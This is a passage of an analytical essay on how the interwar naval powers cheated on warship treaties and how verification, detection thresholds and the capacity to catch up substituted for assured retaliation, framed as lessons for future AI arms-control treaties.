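# Cheating on the Interwar Naval Treaties: Arms Control Without Assured Retaliation, and Its Lessons for AI

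## The naval treaties and the idea of assured retaliation

In the interwar naval treaties, the main naval powers agreed to limit the size, the guns and, for some years, the number of their warships. Diplomats signed the first treaty at Washington in 1922, and the last lapsed when war broke out in 1939. The United States, the British Empire and Japan were the central parties. France and Italy had smaller allowances, and Germany came in later through separate deals with Britain. Each government declared what it was building, but no inspectors visited the shipyards. Japan, Germany and Italy all built ships heavier than they declared.

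A treaty on artificial intelligence would raise similar worries about cheating, and nuclear arms control is an obvious precedent to study, as Baker did in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). But each nuclear superpower could absorb the worst attack the other was able to make and still destroy the attacker, so a few hidden missiles changed very little. Navies in 1922 had no such protection. The naval treaties lasted long enough, and left enough records and ships behind, to give at least part of an answer to how much cheating a treaty can withstand without it.

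### Ships, guns and tons

Naval strength between the wars meant mainly capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the largest guns. Battlecruisers gave up some armour for speed. Cruisers were the next largest, and navies used these fast ships to scout and to protect or raid trade. Destroyers were smaller, carried torpedoes and escorted the other ships. Submarines had proved effective in the First World War, while aircraft carriers were so new that the Washington treaty classed the existing ones as experimental.

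Negotiators distinguished these types by weight and by calibre, the width of a gun's bore. The Washington treaty defined a capital ship as any future warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that weighed more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. A cruiser that secretly weighed 11,000 tons was therefore legally a capital ship, and its owner probably had no right left to build one. In 1930 the negotiators also divided cruisers into heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches and up to 8, and light cruisers, with guns of 6.1 inches or less.

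Weight was harder to define. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship, so it changes as oil and shells are loaded. The Washington negotiators therefore invented a common measure, standard displacement. It covered the finished ship with its crew, guns, ammunition, food, fresh water and all the stores it would carry in war, but "without fuel or reserve feed water on board" (feed water goes into the boilers). It was measured in long tons of 2,240 pounds.

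Because the treaty weight left out fuel, a navy with oceans to cross could give its ships large tanks without using up treaty tonnage. It also meant that a ship at sea weighed more than its treaty figure, so an observer who judged its weight from how deep it sat in the water was not estimating the number that the treaty limited. Ships already in service kept whatever figure their own navy had given them, so the British battlecruiser *Hood* stayed on the permitted list at 41,200 tons, far above the new maximum.

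### Versailles and Washington

The victors of the First World War imposed the first naval limits, on Germany. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) allowed Germany nothing larger than a 10,000-ton cruiser and no submarines, as RGS History's *Britain, France, the Germans, Continental Wars and the Perils of Diplomacy* (2015) recounts. A week before the signing, German crews sank most of their surrendered fleet at Scapa Flow in Scotland.

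That left the victors free to race one another. President Woodrow Wilson's shipbuilding plan of 1919 would have added more than fifty first-line vessels and taken the American fleet past the British, but voters did not want to pay for it. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), an overview by two US Navy historians, ranks money first among the reasons all five victorious powers came to Washington in November 1921. The hosts left Germany out because they thought the Treaty of Versailles had dealt with it.

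The resulting treaty, which the Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) prints in full, capped each navy's replacement capital ships at a total tonnage: 525,000 for the United States, 525,000 for the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Divide by 105,000 and the famous ratio appears, 5:5:3, with France and Italy at about 1.67. (Somogyi and Blanton give 500,000 and 300,000 tons for the three large navies. The ratio is the same, but the treaty's own figures are the higher ones.)

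A cap of this kind, on numbers or total tonnage, is a quantitative limit. The treaty also set qualitative limits on each ship. A new capital ship could have at most 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and a cruiser or anything smaller could have at most 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The two kinds of limit were consistent, since fifteen ships of 35,000 tons make 525,000 tons and nine make 315,000. The replacement schedules ran to 1942, by which time the three large navies would have had exactly fifteen, fifteen and nine ships, all modern. A navy that filled its quota with ships heavier than it admitted would therefore break both limits.

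With a few exceptions, among them two new British ships, no government could lay the keel of a capital ship until November 1931. Governments also scrapped large numbers of both old and new ships. The first American scrapping list had 28 ships, 13 of them still under construction, although the United States converted two of those 13 into aircraft carriers instead. Carriers had separate limits of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 tons for Japan. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

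In return for Japan accepting the smaller share under the 5:5:3 ratio, the treaty froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. The United States could not strengthen the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong. An American fleet sent against Japan would therefore have had to fight far from a proper dockyard. The ratio did not account for this distance, so it understated Japan's strength in its home waters.

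The treaty was to last until 31 December 1936 and then continue until one of the five powers ended it. A government that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice, after which the treaty ended for all five. Apart from war, there was no quicker lawful way out. The other powers would therefore have two years' warning if a government left openly, but none if it secretly stopped complying.

### London, and Japan's departure

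Navies soon built cruisers up to the maximum permitted size, since nothing limited how many they could build. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit the number and failed. France and Italy stayed away, and the countries that attended could not agree on how many of the lighter ships each could have.

A second attempt, at London in April 1930, was more successful. All five Washington powers signed a treaty that extended the pause in laying down capital ships to the end of 1936, though France and Italy could still build the few replacements already due to them. The new caps on smaller ships, in Part III of the treaty, applied only to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

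| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons (18 ships) | 146,800 tons (15 ships) | 108,400 tons (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

Japan kept the old ratio of 60 percent of the American allowance in heavy cruisers, got 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and won equality in submarines. Its total allowance in these classes was just under 70 percent of the American one. Japanese naval planners had long considered 70 percent the minimum they needed to have a hope of beating the United States, so a difference of a few percentage points mattered a great deal to them.

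The 1930 treaty also had an early form of escalator clause, which lets parties exceed a limit when another country does. If a power outside Part III, most obviously France or Italy, built enough to endanger one of the three, the endangered government could notify the other two and raise its own tonnage, and they could then raise theirs in proportion. But Part III gave no matching right to a government that caught one of its two partners cheating.

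The London limits and the first term of the Washington treaty both ended on 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington treaty on that date. The German law chronicle *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints the note, a single formal sentence. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Hirosi Saito separately explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. In reply, the US State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

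Japan left the treaties lawfully, so only what it did before leaving can count as a violation. A Japanese ship completed overweight in 1932 broke a treaty, but the giant battleships Japan began in 1937 did not, even though the navy carefully hid them.

### Germany returns, and the ratios go

By 1935 Adolf Hitler was openly ignoring the military terms of Versailles. Britain chose to replace a ban it could no longer enforce with a limit Germany offered to accept. On 18 June 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the German envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, exchanged the letters that make up the Anglo-German Naval Agreement. The letters limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies (Foreign Office, *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*, 1935). Both governments called the arrangement permanent.

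The 35 percent limit applied, in principle, to each class of ship. On the Washington figure of 525,000 tons, it would give Germany 183,750 tons of capital ships, enough for five ships of 35,000 tons with 8,750 tons left over. The letters provided for adjustments to deal with such remainders. For submarines, Germany could have 45 percent of the British tonnage, and could go up to full equality after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion". Because the limits were percentages of British tonnage, every British ship added to the German allowance. RGS History calls the result "a limitation of expansion agreement", which seems right, because Germany had a great deal of building to do before it would reach the limit.

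The letters referred to a maximum tonnage for individual ships but gave no figure for it. Apart from the Versailles limit, which Britain had just set aside, Germany had no numerical limit on the tonnage of a single battleship until its next agreement with Britain took effect more than two years later.

Japan walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and Italy, under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, would not sign. That left the United States, France and the British Commonwealth countries to conclude the Second London treaty on 25 March 1936. Ratios were pointless without Japan, so the treaty set no quantitative limits. Instead, the parties promised to tell one another in advance what they would build. The treaty's text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the 35,000-ton ceiling and cut the largest gun to 14 inches, though the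 limit would return to 16 inches unless the other Washington powers agreed by April 1937. The treaty also forbade new heavy cruisers before 1943 and held new light cruisers to 8,000 tons. It was to last until the end of 1942.

The treaty was designed for a time when the most worrying navy had already left the treaty system, so it also had a broader escalator clause. If any outside power ordered or built a ship above the limits, a party could announce that it would exceed them too, and after three months of consultation every party was free to do so.

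Japan refused the 14-inch limit on gun calibre, so the limit went back to 16 inches. The treaty had still not taken effect in mid-July 1937, when correspondents expected it to do so by the end of the month, according to a cable in Papers Past, the New Zealand newspaper archive. No general treaty therefore limited the size of battleships in the first half of 1937.

On 17 July 1937 Germany signed a second agreement with Britain, which set qualitative limits and provided for the exchange of building plans (UK Parliament, *Agreement between His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom*, 1937). The Soviet Union signed a parallel agreement. Hector Bywater, the naval correspondent of the *Daily Telegraph*, wrote in an article held by Papers Past that the two agreements would largely remove the "sinister element of secrecy" from naval building. He added that the Soviet Union had kept some reservations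 for its Far Eastern fleet because Japan had stopped disclosing anything. Both agreements took effect on 4 November 1937 (Press, *Naval Agreement Ratified*, 1937).

The 35,000-ton ceiling lasted less than eight months after this. Hansard (1938) records that on 30 June 1938 the British government told the House of Commons that the parties had raised it to 45,000 tons, a higher figure than Britain wanted, and that Germany had signed a similar protocol. Britain said that it would stop at 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European navies would do the same. Italy finally joined on 2 December 1938, after the treaty's main limit had already risen by nearly a third. The Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938) reports that the Italian ambassador received the 40,000-ton assurance straight after he signed.

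| Country | Ceiling on a single capital ship | Cap on total tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | 35,000 tons to the end of 1936; 35,000 again from July 1937; 45,000 from 30 June 1938 | To the end of 1936, then none |
| Japan | 35,000 tons to the end of 1936, then none | To the end of 1936, then none |
| Italy | 35,000 tons to the end of 1936; none until 2 December 1938; then 45,000 | To the end of 1936, then none |
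| Germany | 10,000 tons under Versailles; no figure in the 1935 letters; 35,000 from 4 November 1937; 45,000 from 30 June 1938 | 35 percent of the British total, June 1935 to April 1939 |

Germany ended the 35 percent rule in April 1939. It argued that Britain's policy of "encirclement" had removed the basis of the 1935 agreement, and it cancelled the exchange of building plans on similar grounds (WW2DB, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). In its reply of 23 June, ten weeks before the two countries went to war, Britain pointed out that both governments had called the agreement permanent (WW2DB, *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*).

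### Assured retaliation

Unlike the naval treaties, the nuclear treaties that came a generation later rested on assured retaliation, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an enemy even after absorbing its first attack. The usual means is a submarine armed with long-range missiles, hidden in the open ocean where the other side cannot find it.

Extra warheads add nothing to a first strike if the permitted ones can already destroy every enemy warhead that can be located. Suppose that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each under a treaty. One keeps 600 in silos and at airfields, where the enemy knows the coordinates, and 400 in submarines at sea. The other cheats and hides 300 extra warheads, so that it can strike with 1,300. Even if it destroys every warhead it can locate, the 400 at sea survive. The same 400 would have survived if it had kept to the treaty and attacked with 1,000.

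The result depends on where the 400 warheads are based. If they are also in fixed silos, one to a silo, and each attacking warhead can destroy one silo, an attacker that complied with the limit can disarm its rival only if all 1,000 of its warheads succeed, while one that cheated has 300 more to make up for misses. If the 400 stay at sea and the cheat hides interceptors instead of warheads, stopping 300 of them would leave only 100 to arrive. A violation matters when it lets the cheat destroy or intercept the warheads held for retaliation, which is one reason American and Soviet negotiators in the 1970s limited missile defences as well as missiles.

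This arithmetic let American negotiators accept imperfect verification. The Nixon administration, which opened talks on strategic weapons with the Soviet Union in 1969, required what it called "adequate verification", which meant that the United States could detect evasion large enough to threaten its security, and detect it early enough to respond. The Reagan administration thought "adequate" was too lenient and demanded "effective verification" instead. Yet when Paul Nitze, one of its senior arms control advisers, defined the new term for the Senate in 1988, he described much the same test. If the Soviet Union exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to find out in time to respond and deny Moscow the benefit. In practice, the means of verification changed, since the Soviet Union had by then agreed to let inspectors in.

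Both standards require judging the size of a violation and the time available to respond. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to change who would win, or whether anyone believes a threat. Response time is the interval between detecting a violation and the violator gaining a usable advantage from it, and slow detection is good enough if that interval is long. Together, these judgments determine a party's tolerance, the amount of undetected or unpunished cheating it can accept and still prefer the treaty to no treaty. A party with 400 warheads safe at sea has a large tolerance for hidden missiles.

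The history of nuclear arms control fits this picture but cannot prove it. Baker finds that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, mostly complied with their treaties. For the early ones, each side relied on satellites and presumably on spies, without inspectors. Rules against new nuclear states needed much closer checking, with inspectors measuring the nuclear material in declared facilities, and Iraq still came near to building a weapon. A country's first bombs are a far bigger change than a few dozen more in a superpower's arsenal of thousands, and the country's neighbours may have nothing with which to retaliate. But Moscow's long refusal to admit inspectors would also explain why the first treaties relied on satellites, and Baker's study, which is about detection, does not try to separate the effect of good detection from that of the submarines.

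Assured retaliation may also have provided less protection against cheating than the warhead counts suggest. It is hard to threaten retaliation that would invite the destruction of one's own cities over anything short of national survival, so a cheater might still hope to gain in a lesser dispute. A government that overlooks small violations may also encourage its rival to try larger ones. American critics of arms control made both arguments for years. Still, neither problem changed the number of warheads left at sea, and a Soviet leader considering a first strike had to take all of them into account.

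A battle fleet gave no such assurance of retaliation. The treaties limited the same ships that a cheating state would try to defeat, and its victim had no other means of retaliating. In May 1905 the Japanese navy sank or captured most of a Russian battle fleet off the island of Tsushima in about a day and a half, and by September Russia had made peace. Replacing such a fleet took years. The Washington schedules allowed three years from laying a ship's keel to completing it. A small hidden advantage might therefore decide a war before the loser could build more ships in response.

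Fear of that advantage can do damage even if nobody has it. Baker notes that weak verification weakens deterrence and also gives each party a reason to cheat first, in case the others are already cheating. The nuclear powers could ignore some of that temptation because a rival's hidden missiles did not threaten the forces they kept in reserve at sea. The naval powers had no assured retaliation, since a fleet could be destroyed in a day, so every hidden ton was a possible threat to the whole force.

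## What a violation was worth in models of fighting strength

Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength and got 60 percent at the Washington Conference. The American navy's own rule of thumb for a war in the western Pacific also put the threshold close to 70 percent. Secret tonnage was worth having if it closed some of the gap between 60 and 70 percent, and a simple model of gunnery battles gives a rough estimate of how much.

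### Sixty percent or seventy

Japanese planners expected the American fleet to come to them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine*, a group of instructors at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo had fitted the navy's doctrine to Japan's geography and its experience of fighting Russia before 1912. By the time of the Washington conference, some strategists held that an approaching fleet needed at least 50 percent more strength than the defender, according to Alan Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*. An American fleet of 10 would fall just short of that margin against a Japanese fleet of 7, at 43 percent larger, but would exceed it against a fleet of 6, at 67 percent larger.

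American planners assumed that a fleet lost 10 percent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, because hulls fouled, maintenance slipped, morale fell and the enemy attacked along the way. The western Pacific was about 3,000 miles out, so a fleet of 10 American ships would fight like a fleet of 7. It would equal a Japanese fleet of 7 and be one sixth stronger than a fleet of 6. Even that lead looked thin, since Zimm notes that a direct advance to the Philippines often ended in disaster in war games.

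No ratio could satisfy both navies, since any ratio that made one safe would endanger the other. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, tried to avoid arguing about needs. In a cable of November 1921, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he explained that the ratio reflected existing capital ships, with credit for work already done on unfinished ones. On that basis, he said, Japan's share was nearer 5 than 6, and starting from "general assumptions of national needs" would bring back competitive building. The Japanese delegates counted differently, putting Japan's existing strength at 70.5 to America's 100, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

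Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, asked his colleagues in Tokyo what to do. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes their reply. They considered 70 percent "absolutely mandatory" but accepted less because they knew Japan could not outbuild the United States if the conference failed. Katō agreed to 60 percent and the freeze on Pacific bases. He told colleagues that Japan gained by limiting two much richer powers, even at an inferior ratio.

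Much of the navy disagreed. Another senior officer, Katō Kanji, shouted in tears on the day of the decision that for him the war with America had started. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, he tried to appeal to the emperor to block the London treaty eight years later, when he was chief of the Naval General Staff. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) traces the opposition mainly to that staff. Because the treaty limited how many ships they could have, these officers had good reason to compensate by making each ship better.

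### The square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known answer to how much quality makes up for a missing ship. When two ships fight one, the single ship takes twice the fire and must divide its own between two targets. It therefore loses strength, as a share of what it has, four times as fast as the pair does, so doubling the numbers quadruples the advantage.

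For whole fleets, let *A* be the number of American ships still fighting and *J* the number of Japanese ones. Let *a* and *j* be their quality, meaning the rate at which one ship puts enemy ships out of action. Each side then loses ships at a rate set by the other side's total fire:

d*A*/d*t* = −*jJ*  and  d*J*/d*t* = −*aA*

Watkins follows Lanchester in calling two fleets equal when they lose the same proportion of their ships in the same time. That requires *jJ*/*A* = *aA*/*J*, which rearranges to *aA*² = *jJ*². A fleet's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of the number of its ships. In this model, the difference *aA*² − *jJ*² stays constant throughout the battle, so we can calculate in advance how many of the winner's ships will survive.

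Several people found this law independently. *Weight of Shell Must Tell* (MacKay, Price and Wood, 2016) lists Lanchester in Britain, Osipov in Russia and Chase in the United States. Fiske, also American, reached the same conclusions with tables, and Baudry stated the law in France. Chase had it by 1902, but the U.S. Navy kept his paper secret, as the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) also notes. Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet at Jutland in 1916, told Lanchester two weeks after the battle that the law had "become famous in the Grand Fleet".

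If all ships are equally good, the American fleet of 10 that arrives as 7 has a strength of 7², or 49, against Japan's 6², or 36. To match it, Japan would need ships 49/36 times as good, or about 36 percent better. The table shows the effect of smaller improvements.

| Japanese fleet | Fighting strength (American: 49) | Equivalent in ordinary ships | American ships left after a fight to the finish |
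|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ordinary ships | 36 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 ships, 2 of them 20 percent better | 38.4 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 6 ships, all 20 percent better | 43.2 | 6.57 | 2.4 |
| 6 ships, all 36 percent better | 49 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 7 ordinary ships | 49 | 7.0 | 0 |

If 20 percent of secret extra weight is treated as a 20 percent improvement in a ship, the United States still wins when Japan cheats on every ship in its battle line. But it wins with much heavier losses, which alone might discourage a president from sending the fleet. Cheating on every ship also brings Japan very close to safety by its own rule that an attacker needs a 50 percent margin. Its fleet would be equivalent to 6.57 ships, so an American fleet of 10 would be only 52 percent larger. Cheating on a third of the ships does far less, reducing the American margin from 67 percent to 61 percent.

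A whole extra ship is even more valuable. It adds 17 percent to Japan's tonnage and brings equality, whereas 20 percent of extra weight spread over six ships does not. The British Admiralty faced the same choice between numbers and quality in 1906, when a committee found that the money for four ships of the *Dreadnought* type would buy only three of a faster and better design. By the square law, each of the three would have had to be 78 percent better to match the four, and the committee chose the larger number. A navy under a treaty does not have the option of adding ships, because its rivals can count them.

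### What the arithmetic leaves out

These results assume that one percent more weight makes a ship one percent better, and other measures can easily give a larger effect. In the 1920s the US Naval War College devised a measure of a ship's fighting strength, which Zimm reconstructs. It multiplied the ship's "life", the number of penetrating hits it could take, by its hitting power, which combined rate of fire, accuracy and the damage done by each hit. If 20 percent more weight adds 20 percent to both life and hitting power, the ship is 44 percent better. Six such ships have a strength of 51.8, more than the American 49.

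Fiske thought the law should count gun turrets. If so, extra weight used for more turrets raises the number that gets squared, while using it for thicker armour only improves the units a fleet already has. MacKay and colleagues largely agree, but point out that if one hit on a turret can blow up the whole ship, the unit is the ship. This was a practical question for designers, because several British battlecruisers had exploded at Jutland.

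The loss from crossing the ocean is just as uncertain. The American rule specified a reduction in a fleet's effectiveness, but not in its number of ships. Treating the loss as missing ships gives the American fleet a strength of 7², or 49. Treating it as a 30 percent cut in hitting power alone, as Zimm does, gives 0.7 × 10², or 70. Japan would then need ships 94 percent better to match the American fleet, and secret tonnage on any plausible scale would be nearly worthless. The true figure was presumably between the two, because the rule covered both worn machinery and ships that the enemy might sink on the way.

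Weight is also a poor guide to how well a ship fights at a particular range. Shells fired from far away fall steeply onto the deck, while those fired from closer in hit the side, so a designer with a fixed weight of armour has to choose between protecting the deck and protecting the side. In the War College's figures, the American battle line at full strength inflicted about four times the proportional damage it received at 13,000 to 22,000 yards, but only about twice as much beyond 25,000. The choice of range thus mattered more than an extra 20 percent in weight. In 1925 the college calculated that the British fleet, officially equal to the American fleet, had three to six times the American fleet's fighting strength at 24,000 to 30,000 yards, mostly because British guns could reach further. The next year, Congress began paying for changes that let American guns elevate higher.

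Those calculations do show what worried American officers. They usually put opposing ships within 10 percent of each other, and Zimm reports that a foreign ship 20 percent better than its American counterpart caused serious concern and often led to new designs or refits. That is well below the 36 percent at which the whole fleet would lose its lead in the simple model.

The model also assumes that the fleets meet whole, in clear weather, and keep shooting until one is gone. MacKay and colleagues estimate that if each fleet instead split at random into two parts, the average result would stay the same, but chance would typically change the ratio of numbers by 16 percent and the ratio of fighting strengths by 36 percent. Those changes are as large as the American margin of 7 to 6. Once a battle broke up, luck could easily matter more than 20 percent of secret extra weight, and the weaker side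 had the most to gain from that unpredictability. Japan planned to wear the Americans down with submarines and light forces before the main battle, but in its own war games its navy never found the approaching fleet in time.

In a tally of 99 naval battles published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1937), the smaller side won 43 of the 78 that had reliable figures for which side was larger. This is weaker evidence against the value of numbers than it looks, because fleets that expect to lose generally stay in port, so the battles that do take place include many in which the smaller side had some other advantage. The War College's calculations also left out torpedoes, aircraft and luck, such as a single shell jamming a rudder or exploding a magazine. The square law may not even hold in the air. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* compares several air campaigns and finds a difference between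 attack and defence instead.

Later modellers are more cautious about ranking ships at all. *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) compares fleets of equal cost by the share of each that the other destroys, because "we cannot know in advance how and where the warships will fight". For the interwar navies, the square law is best read as a rough guide to how much a violation mattered. A 20 percent advantage on a few ships was small, the same advantage on all of them was worrying, and an extra capital ship was serious. The law is also good evidence of what officers believed, since nearly every American admiral had trained at the War College by 1941. Their beliefs mattered because the treaty had to keep expectations about who would win stable.

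### What stood in for retaliation

Without assured retaliation, a navy that discovered cheating had to hope it could still catch up. Slow shipbuilding helped. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that capital ships were easy to limit because they took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and reporters could see them. The Admiralty thought nobody could hide the number of ships or the size of their guns, and that a large excess of tonnage would soon be discovered.

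Suppose a capital ship takes three years to build, and a rival notices a forbidden one six months into construction and immediately starts its own. The cheat's lead lasts only six months. If both sides build at the same speed, the lead lasts as long as the victim took to notice and decide to respond, however long construction takes. Extra weight hidden inside a permitted ship gave a smaller advantage than a secret ship, but probably a much longer one. If the rival learns of it a year after the ship enters service, and then needs three years to build an answer, the lead lasts four years.

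Catching up also required shipyards. American industrial capacity had helped persuade Japan to negotiate in 1921, and it remained a background threat throughout the treaty period. Zimm calculates that by December 1941 the United States had 82 surface warships under construction to Japan's 21. A country with that much capacity can safely overlook a violation of a few hundred tons.

For years the United States did not use its shipbuilding capacity even to build the cruisers and destroyers the treaties allowed. By 1936 the ratio of American to Japanese total tonnage was close to 10 to 7. Japan had wanted that ratio in capital ships, and legal American underbuilding gave it that ratio across all classes of ship combined. In the square-law example, even a 20 percent improvement to every Japanese ship helped Japan less than a 10 to 7 ratio would.

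Costlow partly blames the treaties, because Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next conference might abolish. *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, argues that neither London nor Washington would have paid for a bigger fleet anyway, and that treaty limits gave admirals a fleet size to ask for. The second view seems more likely for the 1920s, when voters and treasuries wanted cuts, than for the late 1930s.

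Spare capacity had a more dangerous weakness, which was that it gave Japan a reason to attack before American strength arrived. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper, which Costlow quotes, warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. Missiles on a submarine at sea don't give an enemy this reason to attack early, because they can be fired in retaliation on the first day of a war.

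Distance protected both countries. If Japan's 6 ships had crossed the Pacific the other way and lost the same 30 percent, they would have arrived as the equivalent of 4.2 ships, with a strength of 17.6 against the American 100. To win near the American coast, they would have had to be more than five times as good as the American ships. The United States could therefore tolerate almost any amount of secret Japanese tonnage if it only wanted to defend California, but rather little if it meant to relieve the Philippines. The ban on new Pacific fortifications preserved this difference while the treaty lasted. American planners eventually gave up the direct advance and planned instead to capture bases along the way, which would reduce the loss from distance but take much longer.

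### When cheating is hard to see

The chance of catching a cheat can also make up for a weak reply. Coe and Vaynman model two states that bargain over some dispute. One of them can arm in secret, and the other watches. If they reach a deal, both save the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use part of that saving to reward the other for complying. Without inspectors, the deal holds only if

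δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and *G* is how much better off a successful cheat is than a punished one. The left side is what the cheat stands to lose. *S* is the largest reward the watching state can offer, and that state withdraws it if the new weapons appear or if it detects the attempt beforehand, which it does with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, makes later gains and losses count a little less than present ones.

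Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let *k* be 1, *S* 20, *G* 50, λ 10 percent and δ 0.99. In each period, the watching state then needs an 11 percent chance of detecting an attempt. The required chance rises to 25 percent if the prize *G* is 75, or to 31 percent if the prize stays at 50 but cheating succeeds twice as fast. The extreme case is a prize that, once won, might never be lost. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) warns that a durable lead in AI would leave the leader little reason to accept monitoring.

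Inspectors can raise the chance of detection as high as a treaty needs. In the model, perfect monitoring would make a deal possible even when the victim's reply is slow and weak, because the victim would be no worse off than with no treaty. But inspectors also see other things. In the 1930s British officials feared that visitors would notice how low their stocks of war material had fallen, and American officials feared that Japan would learn about the defences of the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman conclude that monitoring must reveal enough to reassure one side without revealing so much that the other becomes easier to attack, and that often no level of monitoring does both. This problem did not arise for capital ships, because rival states could watch them from outside. The model has only one potential cheat, but an appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends the result to two states that can both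 arm.

The theory fits the naval treaties imperfectly. It predicts that nobody cheats when its condition holds, yet three navies did. Coe and Vaynman answer that spies could not detect small excesses of tonnage, and that officials considered such excesses marginal. That is plausible, and the square law gives it some support, but it depends heavily on the Admiralty's opinion of what was marginal. The model also treats arming as all or nothing and assumes that the watching state never raises a false alarm, although estimating a ship's weight from a photograph often produces false alarms.

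An older group of models, which Coe and Vaynman trace to Downs and Rocke, Wittman, and Kilgour, assumed imperfect detection and was used to study how best to design verification around it. For example, suppose a naval attaché estimates the weights of cruisers with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1,000 tons. If his government protests whenever he reports more than 11,000 tons, it will make a false accusation about one time in six when a cruiser actually weighs 10,000 tons. With twelve such cruisers, it should expect two false accusations, and each could wreck the treaty.

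Suppose it therefore waits for a report above 12,000 tons. An honest ship now causes a false alarm only about 2 percent of the time, but a ship of 11,000 tons escapes notice in five cases out of six, while one of 14,000 tons almost never does. When nobody can weigh the ships, keeping a treaty means tolerating some violations. A sensible cheat will stay in the range where a protest would look unreasonable, and that range widens as the estimates become less accurate.

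These models predict that the naval powers could tolerate a moderate amount of cheating even without assured retaliation. They also predict that cheats would hide extra weight but be fairly honest about the number of their ships and guns. A rival that suspected an excess of 10 or 20 percent on a few cruisers would complain, perhaps enlarge its own next designs, and stay in the treaty. It would react much more strongly to an extra capital ship, or to a similar excess across a whole battle line, especially if it needed to fight far from home. The prediction is wrong if governments rearmed or left the treaty over a few hundred tons, or if they knew of a large excess throughout a rival's battle fleet and did nothing. Inaction alone would not disprove it, because governments might not have known about the excess, might not have believed their own attachés, or might have lacked the means to respond.

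## What the treaty texts and negotiating records say about checking

The naval treaties made it much easier to check how many capital ships a navy had than how much each one weighed. The Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), lists by name the 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep: 22 British, 18 American and 10 each for Japan, France and Italy. The three large navies had to dispose of all their other capital ships, finished or not, apart from two American ships close to completion. Tables showed, year by year, which of the 70 each navy would scrap as replacements arrived. A naval attaché, an officer posted to an embassy to report openly on the host country's navy, could spot a forbidden battleship because its name was not on the list.

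### Wrecking old ships and announcing new ones

Each navy had six months from the day the treaty took effect to make its condemned ships useless for war. Workers had to take ashore or destroy the guns, the turning parts of the turrets, the aiming instruments, the ammunition, the torpedoes and the radio, and then remove either the engines or both the conning tower and all the side armour. Within eighteen months the navy had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. The work was slow, visible from the shore and mostly hard to undo. The US Navy Department tracked its rivals' progress. By August 1923, when the five powers exchanged ratifications, it had counted 18 old British ships disabled, 17 of which Britain had already sold.

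The London treaty of 1930, which NavWeaps reproduces, had a weaker procedure for a few training ships. Japan could keep the *Hiei* with three of its turrets if it removed the armour belt between the end turrets and also removed any boilers that would take the ship above 18 knots. Boilers and armour can be reinstalled, and Japan rebuilt the *Hiei* as a front-line ship in the late 1930s.

The Washington negotiators also tried to block ways around the limits. Their treaty barred governments from giving or selling warships to foreign navies, and from using in their own wars a warship they were building for a foreign customer. It barred them from preparing merchant ships to carry guns, except by strengthening the decks for 6-inch weapons.

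For a new capital ship or carrier, a government had to tell the others promptly when it authorised the ship and when it laid the keel. It also had to give the standard displacement, the length and beam (width) at the waterline, and the draught (how deep the hull sits), and to repeat these figures on completion. The duty to notify also covered a cruiser that a British yard built for Chile, but not one that it built for the Royal Navy. The 1930 treaty filled that gap by requiring similar notice within a month of laying down almost any smaller warship, and again within a month of completing it.

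These dimensions allowed a simple check on the declared weight. A long ton of seawater fills 35 cubic feet, so

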